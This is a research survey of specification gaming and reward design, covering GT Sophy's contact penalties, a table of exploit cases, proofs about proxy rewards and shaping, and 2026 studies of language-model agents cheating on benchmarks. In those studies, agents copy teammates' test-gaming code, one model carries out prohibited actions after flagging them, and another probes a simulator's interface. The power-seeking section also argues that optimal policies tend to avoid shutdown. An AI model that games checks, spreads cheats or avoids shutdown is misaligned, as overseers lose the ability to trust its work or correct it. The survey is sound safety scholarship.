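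To test the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained one version of the agent without the any-collision penalty and another without any collision penalties. They then raced teams of four against copies of the final agent at Sarthe. Both versions were notably more aggressive, as measured by "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty. Test drivers and stewards judged both much too unsportsmanlike, so the selective penalties were not enough without the any-collision penalty. The experiment doesn't show how much each selective penalty contributed, because the team didn't remove them one at a time.

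### The races of July and October 2021

Four GT Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on the same three tracks in July and October 2021. The winner of each race earned 10 points and the last car earned 1, with double points at Sarthe. The October penalties below are those reported for Sarthe, the race with the most incidents.

| | 2 July | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Team score, GT Sophy | 70 | 104 |
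| Team score, humans | 86 | 52 |
| Contact penalties, GT Sophy | 2, plus 1 warning | 2 |
| Contact penalties, humans | 1 | 1, plus 2 warnings |

The agents won the rematch easily, but they received at least as many contact penalties as in July, and more than the humans in both events. These figures don't show that the agents had become cleaner drivers. With only three races in each event, the difference could easily be chance.

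The July agents were also too timid, only a week after earlier versions had been ramming people's cars. The *Peer Review File* published with the paper describes an agent at Sarthe that slowed down and moved over to let a human driver, Tomoaki Yamanaka, pass. The agents also started poorly and couldn't catch cars 50 to 70 metres ahead.

For October, the team enlarged the neural network, made small changes to the inputs and rewards, improved the training opponents and added practice on the situations that had gone badly. The team had combined two separate policies for driving fast and handling traffic in July, but in October a single policy could do both, except at the start of the Sarthe race.

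Eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a nearby chicane. GT Sophy cars could get through fairly smoothly when racing each other, but human drivers made the start chaotic. After trying many variations of the reward, the team used a separate policy, which test drivers found acceptable, for the first 2,100 metres. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, though it recovered to win. The team's tests had shown that an agent trained with a given reward could behave well when racing copies of itself but cause too much bumping when racing people.

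### Practice opponents and human judgement

The agent's behavior also depended on its training opponents. A human might brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would. An agent that had raced only copies of itself would be unprepared for this and could hit the car from behind. Self-play had left Bansal's humanoids similarly unprepared, although in that case the opponent was trained to make them fail.

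Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, using the same match format at Sarthe. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers behaved too much alike. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not competitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents gave the best results on both measures. In the model, accident-prone opponents raise q, which makes giving way more attractive even with the same reward function.

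Training produced thousands of saved policies, and the last was usually not the best, so people chose which ones would race. The team filtered the policies by lap time and collisions, and a committee reviewed scores and videos. The best candidates raced against each other and then against test drivers, whose opinions influenced the final choice. The agents that raced therefore behaved well partly because people had discarded other policies trained with the same reward.

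One reviewer for *Nature* objected that human expertise had gone into nearly every part of the system, including the reward, the opponents and the choice of policy, and that the method had been tested on only one game. The team replied that the need for human judgement was one of the project's lessons, because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship. That is a fair account of what building such an agent takes, but it also implies that the reward function did not produce the behaviour alone.

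Another reviewer, J. Christian Gerdes, whose research uses full-size automated race cars, praised the game's physics but considered it more forgiving than real driving. He also noted that no real race car has driven the tens of thousands of hours that GT Sophy needed for training. The races are good evidence that a combination of penalties, practice and selection can produce acceptable driving in this game, but no evidence that the same penalties would be safe on a road, where a collision during training could kill someone.

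### Later work on contact in racing

Later racing agents have also been penalized for contact. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for any collision and another that grows with the square of the difference in speed. Unlike GT Sophy's rear-end penalty, the formula for the second penalty doesn't depend on which car was in front. This agent drives from camera images and measurements of its own motion. According to Sony AI's retrospective, it outperformed the original GT Sophy on a Tokyo track because it could see which way its rivals were pointing, which can't be determined when each car is represented as a single point.

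*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models could replace the experts who write the reward. The researchers gave a model the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system selected five and trained an agent on each. A second model compared the agents' driving, and one of the researchers commented on the best agent before the next round. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent on the best reward.

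To test sportsmanship, the researchers measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course. An agent passed if neither figure exceeded the worst result among five GT Sophy agents. When a person wrote the comments, all ten runs of the system produced an agent that passed, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote them, only three of ten runs produced an agent that passed.

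The results suggest that language models can write much of a racing reward, but that human feedback still matters for conduct. They come from one car on one track, racing against the game's built-in drivers. The test also uses contact time as a proxy for sportsmanship, and an agent could game it. A brief, violent hit that sends a rival off the track adds less contact time than a long, gentle scrape, although a steward would probably judge the hit more harshly.

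Human judgement is not a perfectly consistent standard either. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents against the same instruction. The participants agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, and the model the system used to compare agents agreed with them 74 percent of the time.

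## What the cases share and where they differ

Unlike GT Sophy's designers, most designers in the earlier cases had not thought about the harm beforehand. The table compares thirteen cases and leaves out the CoastRunners boat, whose crashes apparently earned it nothing, and Gathering, whose designers wanted to study conflict.

| Case | What earned reward | Flaw | Part played by the other agent | Harm | Fix | New exploit afterwards |
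|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyWorld | Leaving descendants | Newborns' energy cost parents nothing | Mate and food | Death | Parents supply the energy | None reported |
| Hide-and-seek, ramps | Staying out of sight | Ramps could go through walls | Obstacle | Loss of ramps | In a simpler arena, no locking of ramps and a penalty for removing objects | Hiders took the ramp indoors |
| Hide-and-seek, food | Keeping seekers from food | Hiders could push motionless seekers | Obstacle | Confinement | Penalty for going near the outer walls | Hiders pushed with a long box |
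| You Shall Not Pass | Stopping the runner | Sight of the blocker upset the runner's balance | Obstacle | Falls | Retraining the runner | New blockers tripped it |
| PAIRED, robotics | Gap between two learners' scores | Adversary could treat the learners differently | Yardstick | Excessive force | Same forces for both | None reported |
| StarCraft, shields | Damage, kills and victory | Regrown shields earned points again | Resource | Repeated damage | A patch, details unknown | Possibly the next row |
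| StarCraft, handover | Victory | Units that left the area got expert help | Labour | None to the helper | New boundary rule | None reported |
| Q*bert | Game score | A kill earned back the lost life | Resource, lured over the edge | Death | None reported | – |
| Elevator Action | Clipped game score | One enemy gave endless points | Resource | Repeated death | None reported | – |
| Football drill | Scoring a goal | Only the goalkeeper could take throw-ins | Obstacle, lured away | Loss of position | None reported | – |
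| Learned Doom | Survival time | Errors in the predicted game | Obstacle | Inability to fire | More random predictions | None reported |
| Highway merging | Average speed | A long wait counted no more than a short one | Obstacle | Long delay | None in the original study | – |
| Gran Turismo | Progress and passing | Loopholes in the rules on fault | Obstacle | Ramming and blocking | Penalty for any contact, larger ones for the worst kinds | None reported, but timid driving |

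### What the rewards paid for

Only the Gran Turismo reward penalized the learner for harming another agent. In the other cases, the reward either had no term for the other agent's losses or increased with them.

Rewarding harm is appropriate in hide-and-seek, where a team is supposed to beat its opponents. It is a mistake when the harm is only a means to what the designer wants. In the StarCraft case, the designers wanted victories and rewarded damage because damage leads to victory. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple model, that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep an agent from ever going on to the final one. In its example, the final goal earns a reward of M, and a faulty proxy also gives M/20 for each time step spent at an intermediate goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state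 before it can earn anything more. If M is 100 and the delay is 1,000 time steps, going on to the final goal earns about 0.1 per time step on average, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5.

The learners treated other agents as part of the environment, so training favoured whatever use of them raised the reward. This could harm the other agents, but StarCraft's built-in program helped the learners without being harmed.

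Designers had also relied on restraint they never specified. A person playing hide-and-seek would be unlikely to shove a motionless opponent into a corner, and a goalkeeper doesn't expect an attacker to kick the ball out on purpose. Human players hold back because of custom or because others would object, and the simulations included neither of these influences.

Exploits seem to come back when a repair leaves agents with a reason to do the same harm. Deducting newborns' energy from their parents' supply removed the gain from eating newborns, and applying equal forces removed the adversary's gain from treating two learners differently. But hiders still gained from keeping seekers away from food after the penalty for approaching the walls, and blockers still gained from a fallen runner after the runner was retrained. In both cases, the agents learned another way to do the same harm with further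 training. The sample is small, and the table would not include a new exploit that nobody reported.

### Why omitted interests suffer

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically what happens to things that a reward leaves out. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A robot receives a proxy reward that includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one included. Raising any attribute uses up some of the world's limited resources. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually maximizes the proxy.

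If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Under a second theorem, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason why the first condition holds, because each further gain in an included attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of the others.

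Their example is a system that recommends videos. The four attributes are advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true utility is their sum, and limited attention imposes the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Suppose the proxy is A + B, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. These starting values are invented.

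| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy first raises utility from 16 to 20, then lowers it below its starting value. In the last step, the proxy gains only 0.14 while diversity and well-being together lose 2.

Skalse's cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen because each room was either clean or dirty. It could raise its proxy reward only by cleaning a whole extra room, which was worth as much as the kitchen. When quantities vary continuously, however, an optimiser can give up a lot of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes.

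The model fits some of the cases well. Cars on Pan's highway compete for space at the merge, and the policy cut the speed of the ramp cars to zero, the lowest possible value. The model doesn't fit the CoastRunners boat, because the other boats' losses freed up nothing it could use, or StarCraft's built-in program, which was more useful to the learners unharmed. The model explains harm where agents compete for something, but not harm as a side effect. Its result about unlimited losses also barely applies to these simulations, where a rival can lose a game or a life but not much more. Utility in the model is the designer's, so another agent's losses count only as far as the designer cares about them.

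Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when optimisation stays beneficial. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses. In the example this is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. At the start it is 0.5 for A and B but only 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. All four sensitivities are equal when each attribute reaches 5, and the designer should then stop the system or change the proxy. This works only if the designer can react faster than the system changes the world, and if the system doesn't waste resources. A designer who checks the proxy early and then leaves the system running would see only the early improvement.

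### What a theory of power-seeking adds

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best policies for many different rewards have in common. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could get from there across a wide range of possible goals. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

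Suppose that turning left leads to one final state and turning right gives a choice of two. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and turning right is best in four of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, the larger side is better under at least as many assignments of any set of reward values as the smaller. Being shut down usually leaves an agent in a single final state, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach.

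This suggests why controlling space and objects is useful for many different goals. But the theorem concerns the agent's own options, not those of its rivals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why. The cases show that this can happen, but they are not instances of the theorem.

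They also don't meet its assumptions of finitely many states, complete observation of the current state, and an optimal policy. Positions and speeds in MuJoCo vary continuously, the hiders acted on limited observations, and a new opponent easily beat Bansal's runner, which an optimal policy would have prevented. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond finite worlds and optimal policies, to many kinds of decision-maker that can be directed towards different outcomes.

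Two of the cases go against the tendency. The StarCraft learners gave up control of their units, and the highway policy stopped its own cars. These cases don't contradict a theorem about most reward functions, but they show that the actual reward predicts an agent's behaviour better than a general tendency does.

### Differences that matter

Whether the designers asked for the harm affects whether a case counts as specification gaming, but it hardly changes how the agent learned the behaviour.

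Only two of the thirteen cases, the ramps that went through walls and the Doom monsters that never fired, depended on an error in how a program computed the world. You Shall Not Pass depended on an error in the opponent's network. The other ten needed neither kind of error, so better physics would not have prevented them.

The training method seems to matter less. Evolution produced the PolyWorld colonies, the Q*bert trick and the Doom controller. It selects whole lives or games, whereas reinforcement learning credits single actions, but both found the same kinds of exploit. PolyWorld is unusual because selection favoured having descendants, and parents who ate their young lost some of theirs. The free energy apparently outweighed this loss.

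Whether the other agent can learn matters more. The same trick worked on the Q*bert enemy every time, whereas OpenAI's seekers eventually found a way round the hiders' ramp defence. Opponents that learn can therefore limit an exploit, although they may need hundreds of millions of games to do so.

### Does "instrumental" imply a purpose?

Researchers often call this kind of harm instrumental, which may seem to imply that a process without foresight had a plan. Turner and colleagues mention critics who think people worry about power-seeking machines because they attribute human traits to them. Many retellings of the cases deserve this criticism.

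An action can be instrumental without anyone intending it. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and this definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants or foresees. The prevention test doesn't either, because it only compares the reward with and without the harm. When Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, he could learn what the food contributed to the colonies without assuming that the organisms had a plan.

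The criticism matters more for predicting what an agent will do next. An agent with a purpose should try something else when its usual method fails. The blocker that won by lying down kept to the same policy when the runner could no longer see it. It couldn't switch methods itself, and blockers that tripped the runner appeared only after new training. Language-model agents are more flexible. The *AgentGarten* seeker, for example, moved its ramp after a failed jump. Describing such agents as having purposes may predict their behavior better than it predicts the blocker's, whatever goes on inside them.

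### A stronger search finds a new exploit

Pan's larger networks blocked the ramp, whereas smaller ones had merged. In the dungeon game NetHack, a better way of exploring led an agent to an exploit that earlier agents had missed. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which it preferred. They turned its choices into an extra reward, which they added to the task reward.

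One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent), but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then had to find a monster and avoid attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software then marked the task complete because it only checked how the nearby character appeared.

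The agent killed one monster and spared another for the same reward, so its restraint was as instrumental as its violence.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that the extra reward had made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, because an agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the exploit. But that agent didn't find the Oracle either, so greater capability led to cheating on a task the agent would otherwise have failed.

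Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the language model's instructions while keeping nearly the same meaning. The agent trained on the resulting reward went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The stronger search made it possible to find the exploit, but a small change in the reward was enough to keep the agent from using it. The method also performed well, though with a lower success rate, in a version of the task where success during a hallucination didn't count.

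### Cheating by language-model agents in 2026

Recent tests of language-model agents, mostly on programming and computer tasks, have had mixed results on whether capability makes cheating worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent across models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5 percent of the tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5 percent and used exploits in 0.9 percent.

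*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracked successive models across five sets of tasks. Violations generally became more common with each release, but fell with GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1. Both results count against a simple rule that stronger models cheat more. However, the models in the second study did not all have the same access to the network and code history, so some of the earlier rise may be due to differences in opportunity.

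Low rates also do not mean that cheating has disappeared. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model tested tried to game the reward, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against it. They had picked tasks that models solve only some of the time, and models may be more likely to cheat on those than on easy ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. AISI used a language model to review the records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. AISI also warns that the consequences could become more serious even if the rate of cheating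 stays the same, because a more capable model may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

*CausalGame* (2026) asked agents to work out causes by experimenting in a simulator. The strongest coding agent it tested, based on deepseek-v4-pro, often probed the simulator's web interface instead, and in one session it inferred a hidden trap from the name of a single data field. This was an environment flaw much like the boundary in StarCraft. The researchers then masked the revealing names and blocked access to the administrative parts of the interface.

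### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether coding agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. The table gives results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments with different designs.

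| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose record of past work was still empty | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rise from 7 to 33 percent came from a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

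A teammate's cheat could spread because other agents take it as permission or because it shows them a method that works, and there is evidence for both. Changing only the label on the same cheat changed how many agents copied it, which supports the first explanation. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, and a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating by single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which suggests that seeing a working method also matters.

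Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final cheating rate to 12 percent. In smaller teams, a warning was much less effective if it came after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

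The other agents here were a source of methods and apparent approval, rather than obstacles or prey. The cheating harmed whoever needed working code. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so testing an agent alone would have missed most of the cheating. Sony AI had a similar problem with agents that raced well against copies of themselves but bumped into human opponents.

Most of the evidence comes from a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But according to Vaid's summary, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. How models rank may therefore depend on the version and the task.

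## Correcting the reward: what can be guaranteed and what has worked

In most cases so far, designers changed a reward after watching an agent exploit it. Other researchers have tried to prove in advance that a reward is safe to optimise. The oldest of these proofs concerns reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards like the ones that helped Bansal's humanoids learn to stand.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

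*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the result, which was that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The circles were around the starting point, though some retellings place them around the goal. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

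A football robot can fail in the same way. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot that is supposed to score goals and receives an extra reward for getting the ball. If the rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for a goal, the robot does better by touching the ball repeatedly than by shooting.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids these loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher in states that look closer to success. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

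F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the agent trains with. The agent gains potential as it approaches the goal and pays it back as it moves away.

The formula follows from a simple requirement, that the extra rewards should add up to the same total whatever the agent does. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

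The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later potential cancels in the same way. Discounting shrinks the last uncancelled term towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. This total depends only on where the agent starts, so the shaping reward changes every policy's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose the bicycle can ride round a loop of three places, A, B and C, where C is nearest the goal. A simple bonus might give 3 points for each move towards the goal. For the potential-based bonus, let A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and let γ be 0.9.

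| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus | Potential-based bonus, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | −4.86 |

The last column adds up to zero, so a lap earns nothing. With the simple bonus, the first lap is worth 5.7 points after discounting. A bicycle that circles forever collects about 21, so it would keep circling rather than ride to a goal worth 10.

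When a run can end, no later term cancels the last potential, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero for the proof to hold. Otherwise the bonus would make some endings more attractive than others.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in general. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer can't be sure without knowing something about that environment.

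The guarantee holds even with a poorly chosen potential, but the speed of learning depends on the choice. Klassen explains that the ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent could get from there, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes tests on a humanoid robot in which potential-based rewards hardly sped up learning. Their advantage was that the results depended less on the size of the rewards.

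### A wrong reward stays wrong

Because shaping of this kind preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If OpenAI had given the CoastRunners boat a potential that rose with its progress along the course, the boat might have found the finish line sooner. But if circling in the lagoon earned the most points before the change, it would still have earned the most afterwards.

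A potential can't discourage harm either. Suppose a designer gives every state in which a rival lies on the ground a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ at 0.99. An agent that knocks the rival down immediately loses 9.9 points. But for every step the rival stays down, the agent then receives

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1,

and the discounted value of these small payments is exactly 9.9. If the rival gets up, the agent receives the rest at once. What looks like a penalty is really a loan, and an agent that profited from knocking its rival down would still profit.

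GT Sophy's reward for passing is close to this form, but lacks the factor γ. If Φ is the distance by which the agent leads, and we ignore the limits on how far away a rival can be, leaving out γ is equivalent to adding a reward of (1 − γ)Φ at every step. With Sony AI's discount factor, the agent therefore received about 1 percent of its lead as extra reward ten times a second. This gave it a lasting incentive to be in front, which the designers wanted, but also an incentive to ram its rivals. An exact potential-based reward would have removed both incentives, and the agent might have gone back to following its rivals.

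### Shaping with several learners

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria instead. The same cancellation applies to each agent while the others' policies are fixed, so a policy that was an agent's best response remains its best response, however many agents receive shaping rewards.

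But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which of them the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small two-player game. The first player chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, each player picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe and matching are both equilibria, but failing to match is not. The researchers trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of four reward schemes.

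| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, in 72 percent of games on average |
| Potentials that favour matching | To match, in 100 percent |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | To play safe |
| Plain bonuses that favour mismatching | To mismatch |

The bad potentials kept the agents from the best outcome, but couldn't make them settle on an outcome that was not an equilibrium. The plain bonuses could, because they included 30 points for reaching the mismatch. After the loss of 10, that left the agents with 20 points, twice as much as they could earn by matching.

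This result shows what shaping could do about the shooting in Gathering, where Leibo and colleagues often found a prisoner's dilemma. If the players choose only once, mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, so no potential can make peace stable. If they meet repeatedly and can respond to each other, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and shaping may help them reach it. Devlin and Kudenko cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which a shaped agent led an unshaped partner to an outcome with a higher average reward.

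### Proxies that no policy can exploit

A potential-based bonus is harmless because it doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could rank policies differently from the true reward and still be safe. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to two policies when the true reward is higher for one of them.

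Two kinds of proxy pass this test. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, so nothing can raise it. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as potential-based shaping does. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other proxy is unhackable if an agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities.

Their cleaning robot example shows that a proxy can be safe for deterministic policies but unsafe once policies can be random. Each clean room was truly worth 1, and a proxy that counted only the attic and bedroom was safe as long as the robot either always or never cleaned each room. Now suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6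 versus 0.5) but has a lower true reward (0.6 versus 1.5), so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer safe.

The general argument is similar, and is easiest to make for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start of a run and keep to it. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither it nor the true reward is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. If the agent chooses the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, both scores rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that some other policy matches the mixture with λ = 0.4 on the proxy and the mixture with λ = 0.8 on the true reward. Switching from this policy to the mixture with λ = 0.6 would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, which cannot happen if the proxy is unhackable. Every policy must therefore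 match the same mixture on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents whose choices depend only on the current state.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies with almost no randomness. It fails when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all the policies without randomness in a world with finitely many states and actions, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

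This exception is of limited practical use. The proof constructs the safe proxy by starting from the true reward and gradually altering it until two policies tie, so a designer would need to know the true reward to follow the same steps. Simulated robots also usually learn with neural networks whose action probabilities can vary continuously, so their possible policies do not form a finite set. Their worlds have infinitely many states, a case that Skalse and colleagues leave to future work.

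The theorem means that a designer can't safely assume that a reward written for a narrow task will also prevent harm to other agents. A reward for winning races, for example, is almost certain to be hackable relative to a true reward that also counts injured rivals.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the definition is very strict. It treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as just as much of a problem as the reverse. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but the existence of such a policy would make the dishwashing reward hackable. Nearly every useful reward fails the test, including many that have caused no trouble. A hackable reward therefore has a possible exploit that training may never find.

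Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the policies available to an agent or the amount of optimisation, unless they give up optimising a reward. They recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, develops one way of limiting the policies. Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it works for behaviour they can picture, such as ordinary driving. The researchers formalise this by running a trusted policy and comparing the proxy reward with the true reward at each step. They call the proxy *r-correlated* if the correlation r between the two rewards is above zero. The two can still disagree completely in situations that the trusted policy never reaches.

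An optimiser may seek out exactly those situations, as the highway policy did when it stopped its cars on the ramp. The remedy is to penalise the new policy for spending its time differently from the trusted one. The researchers compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. If μ is the new policy's share and μ₀ the trusted policy's, the difference between the policies is

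χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1,

where the sum covers all states and actions. It is zero if the shares are identical, and becomes very large if the new policy often does something that the trusted policy rarely does.

The central theorem puts a limit on the damage. If we measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

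The proxy reward is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it and averages zero under the trusted policy. A new policy can raise the average error only by visiting some situations more often and others less, and a change of size χ² in these frequencies can raise it by at most √χ² standard deviations. If the average proxy reward rises by more than this limit, the true reward must have risen too.

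For example, suppose r is 0.8, which makes √(1 − r²) equal to 0.6. The trusted policy has a car stopped on the ramp 1 percent of the time. If a new policy has one stopped there 2 percent of the time and otherwise behaves the same, χ² is about 0.01 and the error can account for a proxy gain of at most 0.06 standard deviations. If the new policy has a car stopped there half the time, χ² is about 24 and the error can account for a gain of up to about 3 standard deviations. A designer should therefore trust a large gain much less when the policy gets it by doing something the trusted policy rarely does.

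The theorem doesn't cover policies that reach situations the trusted policy never reaches, because χ² is then infinite. It also guarantees no improvement over the trusted policy unless some new policy has a proxy gain large enough to make the right-hand side positive.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually compare the two policies' action probabilities instead of the situations the actions lead to. The difference can be important in tasks with many steps. In the diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy looks almost identical to it at every step, but after many steps the patient's glucose can be far outside the healthy range.

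The researchers can't calculate χ² directly in a large simulation, so they train a second neural network to distinguish situations the new policy visits from those the trusted policy visits. During training, the new policy loses reward in situations that the network classifies as unusual for the trusted policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy, similar actions | Proxy, similar occupancy | Trained on true reward |
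|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | – |

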